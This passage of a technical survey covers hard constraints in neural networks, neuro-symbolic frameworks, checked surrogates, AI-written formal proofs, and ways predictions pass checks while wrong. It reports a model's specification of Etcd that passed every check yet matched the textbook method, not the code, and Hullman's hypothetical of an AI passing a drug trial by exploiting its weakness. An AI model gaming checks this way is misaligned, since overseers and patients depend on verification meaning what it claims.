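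Wang, Piermarini and colleagues (2026), in *Projected Stochastic Momentum Methods for Nonlinear Equality-Constrained Optimization for Machine Learning*, also report better results with hard constraints than with penalties. They tested a spring with friction, two partial differential equations and a network of chemical reactions. For the spring, they took all the training points from the first 40% of the predicted time span. The penalty they compared against had a fixed weight ($10^{-4}$ in the spring test), so their method's advantage may depend partly on how well that weight suits the problem.

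These cases suggest that the form of a hard constraint matters more than the fact that it is hard. A hard constraint is likely to help if the data obey the rule and the outputs either share the correction or come from a common function. It is likely to hurt if the errors in the other outputs all end up in one output, especially through a slope or a small difference. These conclusions are tentative because few studies compare hard and soft constraints directly. Pavšek and colleagues expect networks with hard constraints to be harder to train for most thermodynamic problems, where values span orders of magnitude. They also consider the soft-constrained network's 6% deviation acceptable for most applications, in which case enforcing the rule exactly gains little.

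### Extra memory and solver steps in training

The method of Wang and colleagues imposes its constraints only during training. The user picks a small number $m$ of points at which, for example, the residual should be zero, and these become equations $c=0$ for the network's weights. If $J$ contains the derivatives of $c$ with respect to the weights and $q$ is the gradient of the ordinary loss, the basic step changes the weights by

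$$-J^\top(JJ^\top)^{-1}c\;-\;\big(I-J^\top(JJ^\top)^{-1}J\big)\,q .$$

The first term reduces the violation, and the second reduces the loss in directions that leave the constraints unchanged to first order. Projection layers use the same matrices, but here they act on the weights instead of the outputs.

With $n$ weights and $m$ constraints, each training step takes on the order of $m^3+m^2n$ extra operations, and storing the matrix $J$ takes $mn$ numbers. For a million weights and 10 constraints, $J$ takes a negligible 40 megabytes in single precision. With 1,000 constraints, it takes 4 gigabytes, and the extra computation grows about 10,000-fold. The trained network runs at its normal speed, unlike one with an iterative projection layer, but it is not guaranteed to satisfy the constraints for inputs outside the chosen points.

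### Logic and graphics processors

A graphics processor is fast when it applies the same operation to many numbers at once, as in multiplying matrices. Neural networks and many projection layers consist mostly of such operations. A search for proofs, or for answers that satisfy a set of logical rules, takes many small steps that depend on the results of earlier ones, so it often runs on the central processor. This limits how much a faster graphics processor can help. If the network takes 1 millisecond and the symbolic part takes 9, making the network ten times faster only cuts the total from 10 to 9.1 milliseconds.

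Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, compared whole systems on four small tasks, using DeepProbLog, Scallop and DomiKnowS. The first two are based on logic programming, while DomiKnowS treats rules as constraints and can pass them to a conventional optimisation solver. The table gives the time per prediction and the memory used in training.

| Task | DomiKnowS | DeepProbLog | Scallop |
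|---|---|---|---|
| Add two handwritten digits | 2.3 ms, 574 MB | 3.2 ms, 740 MB | 2.4 ms, 581 MB |
| Combine facts about three people and three places | 14 ms, 577 MB | 20 ms, 3,767 MB | 1.1 ms, 297 MB |
| Test properties of two lists of numbers | 70 ms, 1,039 MB | 5.1 ms, 1,588 MB | 0.2 ms, 345 MB |
| Is a red shape above a blue circle? | 61 ms, 1,413 MB | 364 ms, 1,346 MB | 23 ms, 768 MB |

For the same rule and the same kind of input, prediction time differed between frameworks by a factor of up to 300, and memory use by a factor of up to 13. LEFT, a system built only for questions about images, took 3.4 milliseconds on the last task in the table. The times cover the neural and symbolic parts together, and Sinha and colleagues don't include a plain network for comparison, so we can't tell how much of each figure is due to the logic. The tasks are also far smaller than scientific ones.

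Part of Scallop's advantage comes from approximation. DeepProbLog searches for every way to derive an answer, while Scallop can keep only the most probable ones. For example, two digits can add up to 9 in ten ways. If the network assigns equal probability to all ten values of each digit, each way has a probability of 0.01, and keeping three of them gives the sum a probability of 0.03 instead of 0.10. The error is small when the network assigns most of the probability to one value for each digit.

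Compiled logic circuits, which replace the search with additions and multiplications, suit graphics processors better. Sinha and colleagues describe a newer system, DeepLog, that runs such circuits on these processors.

### A limit on the speed-up

A surrogate saves time only if predicting and checking together take less time than solving. Suppose that, as fractions of the time for a full solve, the prediction takes $p$ and the check takes $f$, and that a share $r$ of the predictions fail the check and go to the solver. Compared with an unchecked solve, the speed-up is

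$$\frac{1}{p+f+r}\le\frac1f .$$

The time taken by the check limits the speedup from a checked surrogate, however fast the network is. If the check takes 4% of the solving time, the checked surrogate can be at most 25 times faster than the solver, and at 15% the limit is about 7 times. The catheter checker took about 4% of the solving time on its largest grid and 11% on its main one. Against the faster FEniCSx solver, the check alone took longer than the solve, so no surrogate checked this way could have saved time.

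Failed predictions can limit the speedup as much as the time spent on checking. If checking takes 4% of the solver's time ($f=0.04$), the speedup is at most 25-fold, and sending one prediction in ten back to the solver lowers that limit to about 7-fold. Much larger speedups require a check that takes almost no time and predictions that nearly always pass, as in the power-grid system that was about 1,100 times faster than its solver.

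A surrogate must be trained on solver runs before it can save any. If training takes 17 runs and each checked prediction saves 89% of a run, the savings make up for the training runs after about 20 predictions, not counting the time to train the network. An engineer who needs only a dozen answers would use less computing by running the solver directly.

A user could also check only one prediction in ten, which would divide the average checking time per prediction by ten. The user could then estimate how often the surrogate fails, but would have no guarantee for any unchecked prediction.

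### Who writes the rules

In most neuro-symbolic systems, someone has to write the rules by hand, which requires knowing the science, the logical language and how the software connects rules to networks. Sinha and colleagues implemented their tasks in each framework they compared and found that users have to do most of the work of connecting the two parts. Scallop requires some knowledge of the database language Datalog. DeepProbLog users have to convert raw data into logical queries themselves, and they can't train on two queries at once. One task used two lists, each with one of two possible properties, and one of two possible relations between the lists. DeepProbLog needed a separate definition for each of the eight combinations. DomiKnowS has built-in components for reading data, but it also requires users to define every possible query in advance. Parisa Kordjamshidi, a coauthor of the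 comparison, helped develop DomiKnowS, which may have influenced the results.

Language models can draft the rules. In DomiKnowS, a user can describe a problem in ordinary language, refine the concepts a model proposes, and have the model translate the constraints into logic. Sinha and colleagues warn that these models invent things and their output needs checking, so some of the work moves from writing rules to reviewing them.

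### Deriving an architecture from a theory

In *From Specification to Architecture*, Hevapathige and Seneviratne (2026) propose automating the next step, building the rules into a network. Their "theory compiler" would take a machine-readable theory and produce a network that can't violate it. A symmetry would become a layer that preserves it, a conservation law would become a hard constraint, and a causal diagram would determine how the network's parts connect.

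The compiler would also have to prove that the resulting network is both sound and complete. A network is sound if every function it can represent obeys the theory, and complete if it can represent every function that does. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. For example, if the only rule is $y_1+y_2=1$, a network that always returns $(0.5,\,0.5)$ is sound, but it is useless because it ignores its input.

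The proposal has no working implementation and lists three open problems. The first is designing a language that can express most scientific theories but is simple enough for a program to check. The second is proving soundness and completeness for nonlinear differential equations combined with conservation laws. The third is combining modules, since two that work separately can fail together. For example, one layer might make two outputs add up to 1, giving $(1.4,\,-0.4)$. If the next layer replaces negative values with 0, the result is $(1.4,\,0)$, and the outputs no longer add up to 1.

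Hevapathige and Seneviratne conjecture that a compiled network would be at least as accurate as any hand-designed network that encodes the theory approximately, and would need fewer training examples. They argue that excluding functions that break the theory leaves fewer candidates to choose from. This argument concerns the functions a network can represent and doesn't address which of them training finds. That gap matters in the Clapeyron comparison, where the hard-constrained network had fewer functions to choose from but the largest error on the property with the fewest measurements. One case can't refute the conjecture, particularly since the failures probably came from a technical step that another design might avoid, but it does count against the expectation that hard constraints always give more accurate predictions when data are scarce.

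The modest goal for the next one or two years is a compiler for one area, such as classical mechanics, that automatically derives an already known network design and proves it sound.

### The falling cost of proof

Formal proof used to take so much expert labour that few projects attempted it. In May 2026, Yao's *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* still described verified code as too expensive for most production software.

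The best evidence that language models are changing how much labour formal verification takes is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published in October with the company Theorem. The model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq. Nobody would write proofs this long by hand, since a program of 18,000 machine instructions takes about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction.

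EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a guarantee that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal test. The guarantee covers only 239 specified ways of calling the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a model of one type of processor running Linux.

Computer-checked proofs in mathematics now take less human labour too. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. It produced about six billion tokens (word fragments), or roughly 200,000 per intermediate theorem. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that formalising OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper by hand would have taken 132,800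 hours of work, while OpenAI verified its proof in 17 hours. The saving in labour is very large, even though his estimate rests on a guess that a page of research takes 20 times as much effort as a page of a textbook, and the 17 hours are elapsed time on an unstated number of machines.

Writing specifications hasn't become easier at the same rate. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing what to model. They work for a verification company, so they have an interest in this claim, but the October study supports it. Software generated that study's specifications from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on unusual inputs to detect crashes. In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) goes further and has AI agents write the specifications as well. The agents proved over 1,200 theorems about three real programs and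 found bugs in a drone autopilot, but someone still has to read the theorems to know what they guarantee.

Specifications are harder to find for scientific software. Every program should run without crashing, but a solver for the wrong equations can do that too, as one in the catheter study did. A closer parallel is Claude's proof, also reported by OpenNET, that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib follows its published standard. A governing equation can also serve as a standard, but a solver satisfies it only approximately, so a proof would also have to bound the grid and rounding errors, which takes the kind of mathematics described in the earlier sections.

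Checkers, such as the catheter checker or the Julia program behind the water-wave theorem, are more promising targets for proofs of correctness than solvers, because they are short and their task is exactly defined. Language models could plausibly write these proofs at an affordable cost, and users would then no longer have to trust the checker's code. A specialist would still have to write and review the specification.

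## How a prediction can pass its check and still be wrong

The checks described so far compare a prediction with a written specification, so they can't catch an error that the specification allows. They also can't detect a mistake in the specification, or a difference between the verified program and the one that runs.

### Rules that allow too much

A projection layer leaves a wrong prediction unchanged if it satisfies the rules. In the earlier example, where the rule is $y_1+0.5y_2=5$ and the true answer is $(2,6)$, the prediction $(1.5,\,7)$ passes with an error of 1.12.

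Each independent equation removes only one direction in which the outputs can vary. The distillation column that Iftakher and colleagues used as a test has nine outputs and six balances, so predictions can satisfy every balance and still be wrong in three directions.

A second rule would expose the error in the small example. The true outputs also satisfy $4y_1-y_2=6x_2^2-4x_2^3$. When both inputs are 1, the right side equals 2, but the predicted outputs make the left side $4\times1.5-7=-1$. However, two independent equations determine both outputs, so a user who knew both could solve them without a network. People train networks because the rules they know don't fully determine the outputs, and they need measurements or a proven error bound to check what the rules leave undetermined. Reasoning shortcuts are the same problem with logical rules, because several interpretations of an input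 can lead to the same valid label.

### Rules that are false

Iftakher and colleagues' third example trains a network to learn $y=x^2$ for $x$ between 1 and 2, under the rule $y\le x$. The data contradict the rule everywhere except at $x=1$. At $x=2$, for instance, the true value is 4 and the rule permits at most 2. The best permitted answer is $y=x$, and its mean squared error is

$$\int_1^2(x^2-x)^2\,dx\approx1.03.$$

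The table compares the exact answers with the results on 300 validation points.

| Answer | Mean violation of $y\le x$ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| True function, $y=x^2$ | 0.83 | 0 |
| Plain network | 0.82 | 0.028 |
| Soft-constrained PINN | 0.008 | 0.96 |
| KKT-Hardnet | $10^{-9}$ | 0.99 |
| Best permitted function, $y=x$ | 0 | 1.03 |

KKT-Hardnet's error is slightly below 1.03 because the validation points are a random sample. On the training points it is 1.06.

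Iftakher and colleagues use the example to show that the layer enforces an inequality. They also call its error comparable to the plain network's, although it is about 35 times as large. Choosing the network that violates the rule less would mean choosing the less accurate one, because the true values break the rule by almost exactly as much as the plain network's predictions do.

Testing each rule against trusted data before enforcing it would reveal the conflict. Here the data would exceed the limit by 0.83 on average, far too much to blame on noise. A soft constraint with a small penalty weight can also reveal the conflict. With a weight of 1, the best compromise lies halfway between the data and the rule, and the remaining violation of 0.42 would serve as a warning. The PINN's results match what a weight of 100 would give, where the violation almost disappears.

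False rules can also be hard to spot. In the pooling problem, product Y may contain at most 1.5% sulphur, so the limit should be 1.5 times the flow of Y, but the paper's inequality uses the flow of X instead. With flows of 100 for X and 200 for Y, that would limit the sulphur in Y to 0.75%. This may be a misprint, but a projection layer would enforce it as exactly as the correct rule.

The distillation column raises a similar doubt. With all six balances imposed on it, KKT-Hardnet had a squared error of 0.11, compared with $4\times10^{-8}$ for the plain network. If the data obeyed the balances, moving the plain network's predictions to the nearest permitted points could at most double each error. The squared error would then at most quadruple, staying below $2\times10^{-7}$. So either the data break the balances as coded, or the layer or its training did far worse than a simple projection.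 Iftakher and colleagues mention that raw data may not satisfy known physics, but report checking the data only against the four linear balances.

### A simulation with behaviour of its own

A network trained on simulations can learn behaviour that comes from the numerical method and not from the equations. Rychlik (2026), in *The Evolution of Computer-Assisted Proof in Analysis*, gives a striking example with two quantities:

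$$x_1'=-2x_1-\frac{x_1^2}{1+x_2^4},\qquad x_2'=-30x_2-\frac{x_2^2}{1+x_1^4}.$$

From the starting point $(1,1)$, both quantities fall to zero, because both right-hand sides are negative while the quantities are positive. The system is stiff, meaning one part changes much faster than the other.

Rychlik solves it in steps of 0.1 with Heun's method, a standard method that averages the slope at the start of a step with an estimate of the slope at the end. When $x_2$ is small, the true solution shrinks to about 5% of its value in one step. Heun's method instead multiplies it by

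$$1-3+\frac{3^2}{2}=2.5.$$

The computed $x_2$ therefore grows until the nonlinear terms stop it, then repeats the values 4.61, 7.21, 3.97 and 6.97 forever, although the continuous system has no such cycle. The computed $x_1$ falls to zero, as it should.

The cycle also attracts nearby computed paths. On the line $x_1=0$, one step takes $x_2=x$ to

$$g(x)=2.5x-0.1x^2-0.02x^3-0.0005x^4,$$

and the product of the slopes of $g$ at the four values is about 0.46. A small disturbance in $x_2$ therefore shrinks by more than half with each round of the cycle. A disturbance in $x_1$ does too, since each step multiplies it by 0.82.

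Rychlik then uses interval arithmetic to show that every starting point with both coordinates between 0.78 and 1.22 converges to the cycle. The program covers this square with small boxes, applies Heun's method to each, splits the results, and removes boxes that come near the cycle. The number of boxes peaks at 9,752 and falls to zero after seven steps.

However, the printed program doesn't fully prove the claim about the square. It removes a box if the middle of its $x_2$ range is within 1.3 of one of the four values, even if part of the box is further away. Being within 1.3 isn't enough either, because 8.31 is that close to 7.21, yet Rychlik's formula takes it to zero at the next step, where it stays. The cycle and its attraction don't depend on this part of the argument, but the result for the whole square needs a stricter program.

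A checker that only tests whether each step follows Heun's formula would accept the cycle, but one that uses the differential equation would reject it. At $x_2=4.61$ the equation requires $x_2$ to fall at about 160 per unit of time, but the computed value rises to 7.21. The specification should therefore contain the original equation, not the discretised one. Using steps shorter than 1/15 also helps, because Heun's method then makes a small $x_2$ shrink as it should.

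Rychlik also considers increasing the number 30 in the system while keeping the step the same. The cycles repeatedly double in length until the computed motion becomes chaotic, so a badly chosen step can change the kind of behaviour as well as the size of the error.

### Unknown coefficients and missing physics

Suppose a cup of tea starts at 100 degrees in a room at 20 degrees and cools according to $u'=-k(u-20)$. With $k=0.1$ per minute, the equation gives 49.4 degrees after ten minutes, and a checker could certify that a network's prediction is within 0.01 degrees of that. If the real $k$ is 0.12, the tea is at 44.1 degrees. The equation has a solution for every $k$, so checking predictions against it can't show which $k$ is right; that requires measuring the tea's temperature.

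One measurement may not reveal that the equation leaves something out. Suppose $k$ is 0.1 after all, but evaporation cools the tea by an extra degree per minute. The tea then reaches 43.1 degrees after ten minutes, and a user who has forgotten about evaporation can match this reading by setting $k$ to 0.124. After thirty minutes, the fitted equation predicts 21.9 degrees, but the tea is at 14.5. The fitted $k$ compensated for the missing evaporation in the first measurement, so only a measurement under different conditions exposes the error.

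The catheter certificates cover a range of conductivities, but someone still has to measure the tissue to find out whether its conductivity is in that range and whether it can be treated as constant.

Highfield (2026) points out in *How Science Works* that weather forecasters, engineers and pandemic modellers have an established procedure for deciding whether to trust a simulation, called verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ). He describes a new method by Peter Coveney and Wouter Edeling that brings part of this procedure to neural networks by estimating how uncertainty in the trained weights affects some predictions. In the tea example, such a method could show the uncertainty in the network's fitted curve, but it wouldn't by itself reveal the evaporation.

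### When the check is an experiment

Biology often has no equation to check a prediction against, so the check has to be an experiment. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) contrasts this with mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate takes almost no time or money. In those fields, programs have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades by generating and scoring large numbers of candidates. A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and its result answers only part of the question.

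When few predictions are right, most of those that pass an imperfect test can be wrong. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed drugs work, and that a laboratory test passes 80% of those that work and 10% of those that don't. About 107 drugs pass, but only 8 of them work. If a second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, about 6 working drugs and 10 useless ones remain. Proposing ten times as many drugs, with the same proportion that work, would leave ten times as many working drugs and ten times as many useless ones. A proof checker doesn't have this problem, because wrong proofs fail however many a network generates.

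Zitnik and colleagues propose that AI systems continually review hypotheses as results come in and record which hypothesis led to each result. Scientists would choose which experiments to run. This could make better use of each experiment, but it wouldn't make cells grow faster or shorten the time needed to see whether patients survive.

### When the verified program is not the one that runs

A proof about a network usually treats its weights and sums as exact, but a computer rounds them. In single precision, the representable numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so $(1+10^8)-10^8$ gives 0, while $1+(10^8-10^8)$ gives 1. Graphics processors may add the terms of a sum in a different order from the verification program, so the running network's output can differ from the output in the proof. Differences this extreme are rare because most networks don't add numbers of such different sizes.

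Compressing a network after verification is riskier. If 8-bit storage covers weights from −1 to 1, each weight can change by up to 0.004. In a unit with 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1, these changes could shift the sum by up to 4, although most would normally cancel. A user can handle both problems by proving a limit on the rounding error and subtracting it from the verified margin. For example, if the proof shows that an output stays at least 0.01 above a safety threshold, and rounding can change it by at most 0.001, the property still holds for the network that runs.

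The verified model can also differ from the running program in its logic. Tolmach and Klaus describe SysMoBench, a test in which language models write formal specifications of real software. The leading models' specifications scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the actual code. When the testers asked Claude to specify how the database Etcd keeps its copies consistent, it essentially returned the textbook version of the method from a research paper. That specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Another specification, of the coordination service ZooKeeper, kept old votes that the real program overwrites, so a proof about it would concern an election process that the real program doesn't use.

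Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the code into the formal model with a mechanical translator that has been proved correct or independently tested. Fixing a bug in such a translator corrects every similar case, unlike fixing a single output of a language model. A quicker method, differential fuzzing, runs the model and the program on the same generated inputs and compares the results. It finds some differences but can't prove there are none.

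Checking each output, as the catheter checker does, avoids much of this difficulty, because the check applies to what the program actually produced.

### Does a verified answer count as knowledge?

Some researchers argue that passing a check against a correct specification still isn't enough for science. In a lecture in October 2026, Terence Tao asked how comfortable people would be with an AI-produced cancer treatment that had a formal certificate of correctness and a successful phase 3 trial, if no human understood how the AI had found it. Critics answered that a patient with stage 4 cancer would of course want it.

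Hullman (2026) thinks in *Verification Is Not Knowledge* that defenders of understanding lose this argument when they present understanding as a state of mind, because it then looks optional next to a cure. Hullman bases the case for understanding on accountability, which requires someone who can explain what a claim depends on and answer challenges to it. If the people who wrote a paper can't explain its claims, there is nobody to consult when the claims fail.

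Hullman sees a danger in Tao's example that the AI may have passed the trial by exploiting a weakness in it. If the trial measured only tumour size after six months, for instance, a drug that shrinks tumours but shortens lives would pass. The trial would then have the same fault as the rule that accepts $(1.5,\,7)$, and only someone who knows what the trial was supposed to establish could find it.

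Hullman traces the opposing view to the "value-free ideal", which holds that ethical and social values have no place in judging what the evidence shows. If only correct procedures matter, it makes no difference who carries them out, and AI agents that run them at scale look like the ideal scientists. This history may explain why the view is popular, but it doesn't show that it is wrong.

The mathematician Henry Cohn makes a more practical argument in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), that usefulness can't be separated from understanding because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. For example, a user who doesn't know about evaporation will ask for the solution of the wrong equation for the cooling tea, and certifying that solution won't correct the equation.

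Some philosophers defend the opposing view, called computational reliabilism. *Beyond transparency* (2025) defines it as the view that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that its outputs are true most of the time. The person doesn't need to know how the algorithm works. Medicine supports this view, since doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. In *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, Beisbart (2026) makes a similar point about AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Given its record, we seem justified in believing its next prediction, at least as an excellent approximation.

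Hullman accepts that people want cures and solutions to old conjectures, and that in mathematics a program can verify a proof that no human understands. Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, also notes that proofs are unusual because they can be checked objectively without any real-world experiment. But he objects that solving problems is only a proxy for the longer-term goals of mathematics. In Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), he describes verified proofs of 100,000 lines that even the people who prompted them may not understand.

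The reliabilists judge an algorithm by more than its score. *Beyond transparency* counts expert competence and research culture among the signs of reliability. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds the proper use of scientific concepts and domain knowledge, and ties reliability to the kinds of cases in which people use the algorithm. So a good record on familiar proteins doesn't justify trust in a prediction for a very different protein.

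The two positions are therefore closer than the cancer patient argument suggests. On reliabilist grounds, we have good reason to believe a well-tested predictor without understanding how it works, and a proven error bound gives us a stronger reason to believe a single prediction. Hullman's objection is strongest when a case is new or a claim fails, because someone then has to work out whether the specification, the data or the program was at fault. In the pooling problem, a reader has to know what X and Y stand for to find the suspicious limit.
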